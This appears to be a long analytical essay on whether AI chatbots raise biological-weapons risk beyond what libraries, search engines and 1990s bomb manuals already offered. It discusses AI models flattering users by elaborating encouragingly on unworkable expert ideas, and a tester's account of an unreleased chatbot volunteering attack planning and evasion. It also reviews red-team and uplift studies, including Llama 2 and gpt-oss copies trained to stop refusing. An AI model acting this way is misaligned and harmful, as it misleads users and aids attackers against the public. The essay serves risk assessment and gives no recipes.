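The best-known testimony for this difference comes from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats. According to the New York Times, he was testing an unreleased chatbot one evening in the summer of 2025 when it explained how to alter a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack with it, including how to avoid getting caught. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", he said, and he found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling. The chatbot's developer later added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient.

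Relman knows enough microbiology to recognise nonsense, so his reaction carries more weight than a layperson's. But part of what shook him was the planning, which isn't a microbiologist's subject, and on that he was closer to an ordinary user. Other experts have also been impressed by chatbots' planning. When the Times showed seven specialists transcripts from other scientists, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Readers can't judge the answers Relman saw, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement and wouldn't name the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper to withhold the specifics.

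Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, reports something similar from his own field. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration of the risk for a White House meeting, and he has continued to question chatbots since. Esvelt (2025), in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for the California Assembly, describes a model's answer that relied on a biological fact he hadn't known and that, he says, was not accessible through Google. He was judging a design on paper, however. He had also guided the exchange himself, and he notes that a model identified one especially worrying threat only after skilled prompting, so a novice might have got neither answer.

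The slides also contain a counterexample. In an MIT exercise of November 2023, which had no internet-only group, 20 students and PhDs in technical fields questioned two versions of an open-weight model. The organisers confirmed that the model could describe every route they had mapped towards a certain goal. But one kind of route never came up in its answers, apparently because people with technical training didn't think to ask about it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example shows that they may leave out important information unless the user already knows to ask for it.

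Raising an unwelcome point is harder still. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, Anthropic's models often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. Beginners with bad plans most need objections they didn't ask for. Researchers could measure how often models raise such objections by marking each crucial point in transcripts of novices at work and recording whether the user or the model raised it first. They would also have to check how many of those points people with only the web found anyway.

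### Agents with biological tools

For years, some of the most powerful AI in biology has come as separate programs trained on biological data, for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or helping to design new proteins. These programs are hard to use. A reporter for Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and was soon lost in the results. Anyone using several of these tools has to choose the right ones, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output.

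An agent could take over many of those steps. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, distinguishes two resulting risks. Agents may lower barriers so that more people can use existing capabilities, even if the models don't advance biology at all. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people design things that would otherwise be impractical. Sandbrink made much the same distinction in 2023 between language models, which could bring existing capabilities to more people, and design tools, which could make the worst outcomes worse.

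Of the arguments in this case, the raised ceiling comes closest to describing a new way of causing harm, but it also has the least evidence. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary. It says agents can already begin to choose and operate individual tools, and could soon run several advanced tools through a whole project. RAND, an American think tank, tested seven leading agents on selecting suitable tools and engaging with two of them, and described the existing assessments of this kind as limited.

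More is known about individual computer tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave agents practical biology tasks that used to require experienced biologists. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the comparison group as biologists with PhDs, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years in coding. The agents consistently matched or beat them on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that called for biological creativity, and no agent could automate the whole process.

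These results support the claim that a model can do part of the work, which no book or search engine can do. They don't show that a novice could direct the model, which requires setting the right task and noticing when the output is wrong. NTI's *The AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) says that AI systems which write and run code have opened computational biology to "a much wider group of researchers", but researchers already have training. No one has yet run the experiment of giving an agent and a harmless computational problem to people with no background in biology or coding, then having experts check the results. Even if those people succeeded, that would not, for now, show that they could complete the laboratory work. Remotely operated laboratories exist, but Transformer reports that many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate fully.

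### Ability and motive

Amodei has another reason to think that the five differences, if all are real, would greatly change the danger: they would help a different sort of person. He argues that the people now able to cause an epidemic are mostly highly educated, with stable careers and much to lose, and that such people seldom want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill, which a capable enough model would provide.

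A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 are able to commit mass murder and 1,000 want to. If ability and motive were unrelated, about one person would have both. If able people were a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, the expected number would be about 0.1. If a model then gave the ability to one in ten of the 1,000, about 100 people would have both, a thousandfold increase, even though 90% of the would-be murderers would still be unable to act.

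Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology finds the same observation more reassuring. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. She told Transformer that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it. That is a good reason not to fear biologists, but it offers little reassurance about people who want to carry out an attack but lack the skill.

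The "one in ten" is the weak point of the arithmetic, and Amodei comes close to saying so. The best objection he knows is that dangerous people might not use models even if the models could help them. The process might take months even with a model's help, and he doubts that most disturbed individuals have the patience. If only one in 1,000 would see it through, the expected number in the example would be about 1 instead of 100. Amodei still thinks this is "very flimsy protection", because organised terrorists can be patient and a rare motive has to occur only once.

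### Tutors, forums and search engines

A good tutor could do much of what a model does for the baker, and so could the members of a baking forum, if the baker can wait for a reply. Compared with them, the model is mainly quicker or cheaper.

The gap between an AI model and a human tutor could be much wider for weapons, because people can refuse to help. A virologist who received a suspicious question might ignore it or call the police. Sandbrink notes that the need to coordinate large teams in secret hampered the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and probably terrorist groups too. An assistant that replaced some of the team would remove that obstacle. But a company's model may also refuse, and the company's staff may be watching for misuse, so the gap is widest when the safeguards fail or when someone runs an open-weight model privately. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology,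 adds that chatbots change how people acquire early knowledge but don't remove the physical constraints on what they do next.

Models have a serious weakness as tutors because they can't reliably tell when a pupil is going wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, points out that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Esvelt accepts this, and his slides say that few users are competent enough to correct a model's errors and that a misleading answer, unlike a nonsensical one, could fool even a knowledgeable person. Sandbrink expected in 2023 that made-up answers would probably disappear as models improved, but in May 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's own evaluators still found them regularly.

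Errors compound when a task depends on many pieces of advice. Suppose it needs ten, each is right 80% of the time, and the user can't spot mistakes. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95% reliability, the chance rises to about 60%. A sceptic who correctly judges one model nearly useless to a novice could therefore be wrong about a successor that is only somewhat more accurate. Troubleshooting is valuable for the same reason, since a user who can find and fix a mistake doesn't need all ten pieces to be right the first time.

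Search engines also changed who could find information. Before them, someone without access to a university library might never have come across a specialist paper. Anthropic describes a progression from printed manuals to web searches to asking an AI, and expects people looking for weapons information to take this latest step as they took the earlier ones. That history suggests that easier access is not new in itself. But it can't show how many would-be attackers found what they wanted and then failed to understand or apply it. A model could help those people in ways that a search engine didn't.

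## The view that the added risk has to be measured

Those who hold the third view want evidence of what a model adds to the tools people already have. Comparing the model to a library or a tutor can't establish how many people it would help, or by how much. Someone can accept that much weapons knowledge is public, and that a patient tutor is more useful than a shelf of books, and still not know whether chatbots raise the chance of an attack by 1% or tenfold.

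### Two experiments without a web-only group

The demand for such evidence grew largely out of the two chatbot experiments from 2023 that 1a3orn criticised for lacking a comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one. Three groups of three or four people on an MIT course, none with graduate training in the sciences, had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4 and Bing, and members could use search engines on their own devices. The groups reported that the chatbots had named viruses that experts worry about and pointed to published methods.

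Soice and colleagues concluded that models would make pandemic viruses accessible to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists had credibly identified such viruses. They conceded that chatbots could not yet give a non-expert enough guidance to reliably cause a pandemic, and called their work a qualitative classroom exercise.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, did make a comparison, but of another kind. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, who spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2. One was Meta's own version and the other lacked its safeguards. The participants played terrorists who state their intentions openly, and they tried to learn how to obtain a virus from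 a past pandemic, searching the web as needed. (The organisers chose a virus that they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, because people have built up immunity to its descendants.)

Meta's version almost always refused overtly malicious requests, while the other version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close, and the models' invented facts wasted a lot of the participants' time. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the safeguards, but not how much either version helped beyond what participants could have found on the web.

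Gopal and colleagues answered that they were mainly concerned about future models. They had asked for openly malicious requests because a future model with near-perfect safeguards would refuse those, just as Meta's version did. They also expected later models to be more accurate and complete. They wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but that future ones would.

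Models have improved enormously since then, but the argument also depends on a widening gap between models and the web. An experiment that didn't measure that gap in 2023 can't provide the starting point for a trend. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague at SecureBio, liked several things about the paper but thought its intended message was unsettled.

### Six steps for judging a misuse risk

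In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out what a complete argument would need. They borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. They wrote their six steps for open-weight models, but the steps suit any model once the analyst has chosen a baseline. Applied to biological misuse, they look like this:

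1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the harm, how someone would cause it, and who that person is and what resources they have. A novice who wants to obtain a known pathogen and a state laboratory that wants to improve one are separate threats, and a chatbot that helps the novice may be useless to the laboratory.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the model. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. That gives some idea of who is already capable. The analyst would also need to know how many other people could join them by using the web, and nobody has a good figure for that.
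3. Describe the existing defences. These include controls on materials, checks by companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and people's immunity to older viruses. A control on materials works the same way whether the attacker learned from a book or a chatbot. Where such controls are strong, extra information does less harm.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. This is where the web-only group belongs, and the test should measure what people accomplish with each tool.
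5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. In cybersecurity, defenders can use models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Biology looks harder. Covid-19 spread around the world within weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how attackers will adapt.

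Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The study by Gopal and colleagues, their example for biology, identified the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but omitted the other four steps. For instance, it proposed making developers carry liability insurance for catastrophes without evidence that this would work. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the incomplete studies didn't, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though they noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. They judged the research of early 2024 insufficient to settle the question.

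Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable marginal risk when they applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without much skill produce them, and victims had already come forward. They found a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws. Biology is harder to assess than either because there are no AI-assisted attacks to examine.

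### The evidence in 2024 and since

By the end of 2024 there was more research to review. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) examined public research on chatbots that help people find information and plan, and on specialised AI tools that help design biological agents. Kapoor and Bommasani were among the co-authors, so it wasn't a wholly independent check on their earlier paper. Other co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, two companies that build language models.

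Peppin and colleagues found the studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods or in what they disclosed. Their table lists four experiments on chatbots, beginning with the MIT classroom exercise. Only the other three compared models with the internet. Two found no statistically significant gain. In the third, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models and reported "minor uplift" but did not say how many people took part. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which misuse of design tools had caused real-world harm, and noted that using them effectively takes expertise and materials that are expensive or hard to obtain.

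Peppin and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate biological risk, though they added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the potential risk altogether. Their conclusion about existing models goes a little further than the evidence, because a small trial that finds no statistically significant gain may have missed a real one. They also cite in support a US commission on biotechnology, which decided in January 2024 that models didn't significantly raise the risk because they offered no information that wasn't already on the internet. But a model could add to the risk without offering any new information.

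Their more durable point was that they knew of no experiment connecting better access to information with the later stages of an attack. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories.

The conclusion about existing models soon became outdated. In 2024 OpenAI said its o1 models posed limited risk because they couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had reversed this assessment by April 2025. OpenAI later treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. That was a decision about precautions, and it doesn't show outsiders how large the effect is. Researchers have also run further controlled trials, including *LLM Novice Uplift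 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), so the lack of a web-only group is less of a problem than it was in 2023.

### Small steps from one model to the next

Choosing the baseline is hard, as OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025 shows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model. They trained a private copy to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models that other companies had already released.

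The altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open models. They acknowledged that they had underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models, because they hadn't given those models the same extra training. The true gap between gpt-oss and its rivals was therefore probably smaller than the one they measured, which strengthens their conclusion.

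The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The study used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by defeating o3's safeguards. If those safeguards usually hold, an open model of similar ability adds more risk than the scores suggest, because attackers can remove the open model's safeguards and run it privately. The study also compared models with one another and, on some tests, with human experts. It didn't test novices using only the web, so it can't show what gpt-oss adds to a search engine.

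Comparing each model only with existing ones also lets small increases in risk build up. If each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous one, then after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though every developer could truthfully report a small increase. A trial that can only detect a doubling or more would miss every one of these increases.

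Comparison with existing models still makes sense when a single company is deciding whether to release a model. If people already have several open models of similar ability on their computers, withholding one more prevents little harm. A legislator considering rules for all developers needs to know how much risk all models together add, which requires comparing them with what people could find on the web without AI.

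OpenAI's approach partly guards against this build-up. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. The second was whether an attacker could train the model to reach High capability, and the company's safety advisers concluded that it fell short even after OpenAI's best efforts. The High threshold is fixed, so it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a stronger model, but it helps only if OpenAI sets it at the right level and keeps it there.

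### A web that already contains AI

Using the web without AI is also becoming difficult, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Wallace and colleagues included an AI search service, Perplexity Deep Research, among the products they used for comparison.

Suppose that 20% of novices complete a harmless test task with a plain search engine, 35% with a search engine that shows AI answers, and 40% with a chatbot (all invented figures). The chatbot adds 20 percentage points over plain search and 5 over AI search, and both figures are correct. A government could hope to remove the 5 points by restricting chatbots and leaving AI search alone, whereas the 20 points are closer to what AI has added altogether. A trial that reports only the smaller figure could make chatbots look nearly harmless just because the comparison group was also using an AI model.

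Researchers could run both comparisons by turning AI answers on for one web group and off for another. The second group's web would still differ somewhat from the web of 2022, since many newer pages contain text that people produced with a model. Researchers also couldn't substitute an old web-only result for a new one, because the web has also changed in ways unrelated to AI.

### Deciding before the measurements are in

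Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further interventions if the marginal risk proves significant once researchers have reduced the uncertainty. They also say that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. These points are in tension because if a good trial shows a large added risk a year after a release, nobody can recall the copies.

Soice and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the other side, since in their view the consequences of failure in pandemic biology are arguably too severe to take chances. Peppin and colleagues, by contrast, begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. No uplift trial could decide between these rules, because they concern what to do when the trials are inconclusive.

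A rough calculation shows why someone might act without proof. If there is a 5% chance that releasing a model would cause 1,000 deaths a year, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. A restriction that prevented those deaths and had few drawbacks could be worthwhile, even though it would probably prove unnecessary. However, anyone can produce a frightening total by inventing a small probability of a huge disaster, and people could have done so for search engines. The 5% therefore needs some support, which requires measuring the risk.

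The added risk can be measured without waiting for an attack. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, and an uplift trial can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it. Some precautions also make sense whatever the trials find. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* warns that looking only at AI may draw attention away from existing gaps in biosecurity. Soice and colleagues recommended that every company selling made-to-order DNA screen its orders, which would hinder attackers whether or not they had used a chatbot.

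## Bomb recipes in libraries and on the early web

People who call the AI alarm a panic often say that earlier alarms over dangerous information came to nothing. Bomb-making instructions are a good test of this claim because they were in libraries long before they were online and police have investigated many bombings. The claim could mean that nobody used the information, that it didn't increase the number of attacks, or that it didn't lead to weapons capable of killing thousands, and the evidence is different for each.

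### Asking a librarian for a bomb

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library-school student, asked for bomb-making information at six public and seven academic libraries. According to Rootes (2003) in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach*, he tried to seem like a person of questionable character and first made sure that he was speaking to the reference librarian. He asked for information on building a small explosive, then asked whether it could blow up a suburban house.

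*PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* (Holt, 2003) reports that the librarians gave Hauptman "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective) assistance". A suspicious-looking stranger could therefore get a professional to search for bomb-making information for him. Hauptman didn't build anything, and he didn't compare the librarians' help with what he could have found alone in the catalogue. The chatbot experiments of 2023 also lacked that comparison. Hauptman's experiment was also small, with one man visiting 13 libraries.

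For his 1989 follow-up, *I Want to Find Out How to Freebase Cocaine*, Robert Dowd asked reference librarians about an illegal drug. The study is relevant to how librarians treat suspicious requests, but not specifically to access to weapons information.

Hauptman was mainly interested in what librarians ought to do, and he thought their responsibility for the community's safety outweighed their commitment to a reader's right to seek information. John Swan, who debated him, replied that "Reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". Bunge takes a middle position in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, arguing that a librarian shouldn't withhold help because of a vague suspicion but may refuse someone who clearly intends to hurt people. It is unclear how much a librarian can tell about someone's intent from a question about blowing up a house. Holt points out that the man asking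 might have been writing a thriller.

*Libraries and national security*, a history in the journal First Monday, describes an order from military intelligence in the spring of 1918 for American libraries to remove material on explosives and report the names of anyone who asked for it. Libraries readily complied. The War Department issued a similar order in 1942, covering munitions and code-making, and the American Library Association forwarded it to 187 libraries. Some librarians who hadn't received it complained about being left out. After the war, the association opposed censorship much more strongly.

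By the time Congress began to worry about the internet, instructions for explosives had been available in print for decades. The baseline for judging what the web added was therefore what a person could already find in a library with a librarian's help.

### The Feinstein proposal

On 11 May 1995, less than a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that bomb-making guides were readily available on the internet, in bookstores and even in public libraries. He cited a news article reporting that someone had posted directions for a similar bomb within hours of the attack. The US Senate Judiciary Committee published the hearing record as *The availability of bomb-making information on the Internet* (1997).

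Senator Feinstein proposed her amendment on 5 June. It would have made it a crime to teach bomb-making, or to distribute instructions "by any means", if the person intended them to be used for a crime or knew they likely would be. The Senate approved it unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final antiterrorism bill and ordered the Attorney General to study the matter instead. In April 1996 Senator Biden tried to restore it but lost 51 to 48. Feinstein attached it to a defence bill that June. The Senate again approved it unanimously, and negotiators again removed it. *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) notes that it became law in 1999, after the Justice Department proposed changes to help it survive a constitutional challenge.

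This history only partly fits the pattern Thierer describes, in which panic about a technology leads to hasty proposals for laws. Feinstein acted within weeks of the bombing, but her proposal took four years to pass, with an official study along the way. Whether it applied depended on what the person sharing the instructions intended or knew. She told the Senate that she didn't want to prohibit legitimate publication, such as the information on explosives in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

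### What anyone could find in 1997

The study came from a committee of Justice Department lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). Some members looked for bomb-making instructions in reference sources and online, investigators went through their case files, and lawyers reviewed existing law. The US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them.

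A "cursory search" of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to bomb-making information. The FBI's explosives unit had a collection of about 48 underground publications, all easy to buy. Manuals for soldiers, miners and road builders were equally useful to a bomber, as was a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland. One committee member found the titles of more than 110 texts on a single website, all of which a user could read and print.

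The 110 texts don't necessarily contain more material than the 50 books, because a text on a website might be a page long or a copy of another text on the same site. At least two of the online texts that the US Department of Justice describes seem to have been adapted or excerpted from existing handbooks. The web was partly a new way of distributing old material, as people now say of chatbots. The committee didn't test how much easier the web made it to find instructions, for example by asking some people to search a library and others to search online.

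Unlike readers of a book, people on the internet could ask questions and get replies. In August 1996 someone on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, asked for the recipe for a military explosive. A detailed answer appeared the next day, with a warning that the explosive probably couldn't be made in a kitchen. Earlier that month another user had complained that he nearly blew his arms off trying a recipe from the group. Someone replied that it was his own fault and that he should "quit sniveling".

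In 1996, strangers were already answering questions about explosives and hearing about each other's failures. This was a crude form of the interactive help that people now fear AI models will give, but it depended on someone being willing to answer, and no one guaranteed that the advice was good.

### Bombers who used the manuals

Some bombers did use published instructions. In the clearest case in the study, a suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted that he had built his bomb from information in *Reader's Digest*. The magazine had described the bombs of the man who killed Robert Vance, a federal judge, in a detailed article about the hunt for him, which a rule aimed at underground manuals would not have covered.

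In November 1995 three people in Oklahoma began building a bomb to destroy the offices of a civil-rights organisation. According to the US Department of Justice, they followed one manual until they learned they needed another component, then turned to a second book for that. The FBI arrested them before they could attack.

Other cases rest on what investigators found in suspects' homes. The man who murdered Judge Vance owned a copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a well-known manual from 1971. People connected with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six, had manuals copied from American books. Investigators believed the suspects had brought these copies into the United States from abroad.

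The US Department of Justice says that possessing a bomb manual is often strong circumstantial evidence of using it. That seems fair when the owner also made a bomb, but it doesn't show that the owner needed the manual. Of eight further federal cases that the department lists, four involved bombers who read, bought, consulted or used a manual to learn what to do. Their sources included gun shows, a Marine Corps training manual and a police academy library. In the other four cases, investigators or courts recorded only that the suspects had such literature.

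The main figure for the internet comes from the ATF, which reported that between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects had got online. The web opened to the public only in 1991, so most of these cases probably date from the last few years of the period.

The figure could be too low or too high. It leaves out bombers who read instructions online but didn't keep them, and bombers the police never caught. But it includes anyone who had downloaded a text, whether or not they followed it, and people who would have used a library book if they hadn't been online. It does refute the claim that no bomber got instructions from the early internet.

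The instructions also endangered people who weren't terrorists. In August 1996 two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned when they tried to make an incendiary mixture using information from the internet. Such injuries are easy to overlook in a debate about terrorism, but they were among the more foreseeable results of putting recipes within children's reach.

### The nearly four-fold rise in bombings

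In 1997 the US government couldn't say whether the instructions had led to more bombings. An FBI survey had found that bombing incidents in the United States increased almost four-fold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI hadn't tried to relate the increase to the availability of instructions. The Department of Justice admitted that it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, was due to the instructions.

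This gap matters because the four-fold rise looks at first like the strongest evidence for the alarm. There is some reason to doubt that the web caused it, since most of the period came before ordinary households had access. Printed manuals were available throughout and might have contributed if more people were buying them, and some early users exchanged texts by modem before the web existed. The rise could also have come from changes in crime, in reporting or in what the FBI counted.

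Knowing how many bombers had manuals wouldn't show how many bombings removing the manuals would have prevented, either. Suppose police found instructions in 300 bombing cases in a year (an invented number). Removing the instructions would have prevented all 300 bombings if the bombers had no other way to learn the same thing, but none if they could all have learned it from a friend or by trial and error.

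A better study could have compared places that got internet access early with similar places that got it late. If bombings rose earlier in the first group, and other crimes didn't, that would be reasonable evidence of an effect. Even then, a small effect would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

The study's forecast went further than its evidence. After reviewing the cases, the US Department of Justice concluded that published instructions "may play a significant role" in helping criminals. It then reported that the FBI and the ATF expected the instructions to "continue to play a significant role". "Continue" implies that the role was already significant, which the cases hadn't established.

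The journalist Declan McCullagh attacked the study within days of its release. In *Bombs Away*, McCullagh (1997) wrote that "Internet fear-mongering is back in vogue inside the White House" and accused the Clinton administration of escalating its "assault on the Net". He objected to the warning that the internet offered recipes to anyone "with a modem" and to the proposal for a new law.

He had a point about emphasis. Much of the study's evidence concerned print, and counting the texts on one website is better for shocking readers than for measuring a risk. But it's hard to dismiss the whole document as fear-mongering. It described the books in the Library of Congress at length and discussed the limits that free speech places on any law. It also included an admission that the rise in bombings couldn't be connected to the information, which someone who only wanted to frighten Congress would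 have had good reason to leave out.

As in the present dispute, both sides had a valid point. Officials had real cases of people using the recipes. Their critics could fairly say that nobody had shown the internet was making the country more dangerous, and neither side had measured how much risk it added.

### Bombings after the web spread

Later attacks were further evidence that the concern was not imaginary. In April 1999 David Copeland, a British neo-Nazi, planted three nail bombs in London, which killed three people and injured more than 100. He had downloaded bomb-making manuals from the internet and acted alone, so his case is closer than most to the one people feared, in which an isolated person who wants to kill finds written instructions.

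The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds. The two brothers responsible had access to an online al-Qaeda magazine with bomb-making instructions, and many people took the attack as proof of the danger of such magazines. However, prosecutors said in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have had difficulty making the bombs without training or help from others, so the instructions alone may not have been enough.

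In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Michael Kenney argued that Islamist militants could get written technical knowledge online, but that it was a poor substitute for practical, largely tacit know-how, which they usually acquired through training or experience. This helps explain why many plots fail even though the instructions are available. Attackers like Copeland do occasionally succeed, though, and simple weapons take less practice than complicated ones.

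In *Why the Internet Is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014), David Benson pointed out that internet access had spread around the world without a corresponding rise in completed attacks by transnational groups such as al-Qaeda. His explanation was that governments gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do, since people who communicate and search online leave traces that security services can follow.

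Benson's result is the best support here for the view that the alarm was exaggerated, but it concerns international networks, and a lone bomber who downloads a manual and talks to nobody leaves fewer traces than they do. The result also shows only the net effect. If the internet made attackers 20% more effective and police 20% better at stopping them, the number of attacks might hardly change, even though the information had helped the attackers. Governments also spent much more on counterterrorism after 2001, which could have prevented an increase in attacks.

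For *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Paul Gill, Emily Corner and colleagues collected data on 223 people convicted of terrorism offences in the United Kingdom. Those who had planned an attack were more likely to have learned online than those who had only given other kinds of support. People who carried out bombings were also more likely than the rest to have learned online, while those who carried out unarmed assaults were less likely. This is what one would expect if attackers look for instructions when their chosen method requires them.

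It could also mean that people who have already decided to build a bomb go looking for a recipe, and would find one elsewhere if the web didn't have it. Gill and colleagues found that people who met other extremists in person were also more likely to learn online, so the internet seems to have added to personal contact without replacing it. Everyone in the data had been convicted, so the study couldn't show how many people found instructions and never used them, or how many attacks the web had caused.

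In *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (2021), Joe Whittaker found a similar mixture of online and offline activity among the 231 terrorists he studied. They used the internet heavily, both to contact one another and to learn about what they planned to do. He also found some reason to think that using it made them less likely to succeed, which would fit Benson's argument about traces. But people who are active online are easier for police to catch, so a sample of known terrorists may overrepresent them.

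Together, these studies suggest that the internet is unlikely to have caused a large, general increase in terrorism. They don't rule out a smaller increase, particularly among people acting alone, because an extra attack every few years would barely change the totals.

### Weapons that did not follow

The record is more reassuring for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The US Department of Justice knew of no one who had used published bomb-making information to build a device that produced a nuclear explosion, although several books claimed to explain the fundamentals. No terrorist has done so since. The department did know of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half used sketches or phrases from public material, including thrillers, which made the threats sound more convincing.

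Two cases involved ricin, a poison. Beginning in 1991, four members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned how to make it from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested them while they were considering attacks on tax officials, federal marshals or local sheriffs. In 1993 Thomas Lavy tried to cross into Canada with ricin, four guns and $89,000 in cash. He owned mail-order books on making the poison. He killed himself before his trial.

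The US Department of Justice calculated that Lavy had enough poison to kill more than 32,000 people if each received a separate dose. The figure counts lethal doses and doesn't predict how many people would have died. Neither case led to a mass poisoning, but in both, people with access to published instructions went beyond idle curiosity, and in Minnesota the police stopped the plan.

These absences have more than one explanation. The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the closely guarded material, as 1a3orn noted. Ricin has no such obstacle, and the lack of a mass poisoning may be due more to arrests, the difficulty of reaching many victims and the small number of people who try. Aum Shinrikyo did kill people with nerve gas, but the cult was a wealthy organisation rather than a novice working from a pamphlet.

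Congress had reason for alarm despite the absence of these weapons. The legislation was mainly about explosives, and the bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 168 people. One can reasonably argue from this history that published instructions rarely lead to weapons of mass destruction, but not that they are harmless, since bombers have used them.

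## Weapons-relevant science in the open literature

The worry about chatbots mainly concerns weapons that could kill thousands or millions of people, while most homemade bombs kill few or none. Published science on nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses is therefore a closer precedent than underground bomb manuals. Governments, editors and scientists have argued over such work several times since the 1960s, and officials tried to stop its publication a few times.

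### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. American analysts were then wondering which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb, and the experiment tested how far such a country could get without stolen secrets.

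The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that the physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a committee member's expression revealed that they were on the right track. They finished their design by the end of 1966. One of them, David Dobson, recalled that a Livermore weapons designer later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

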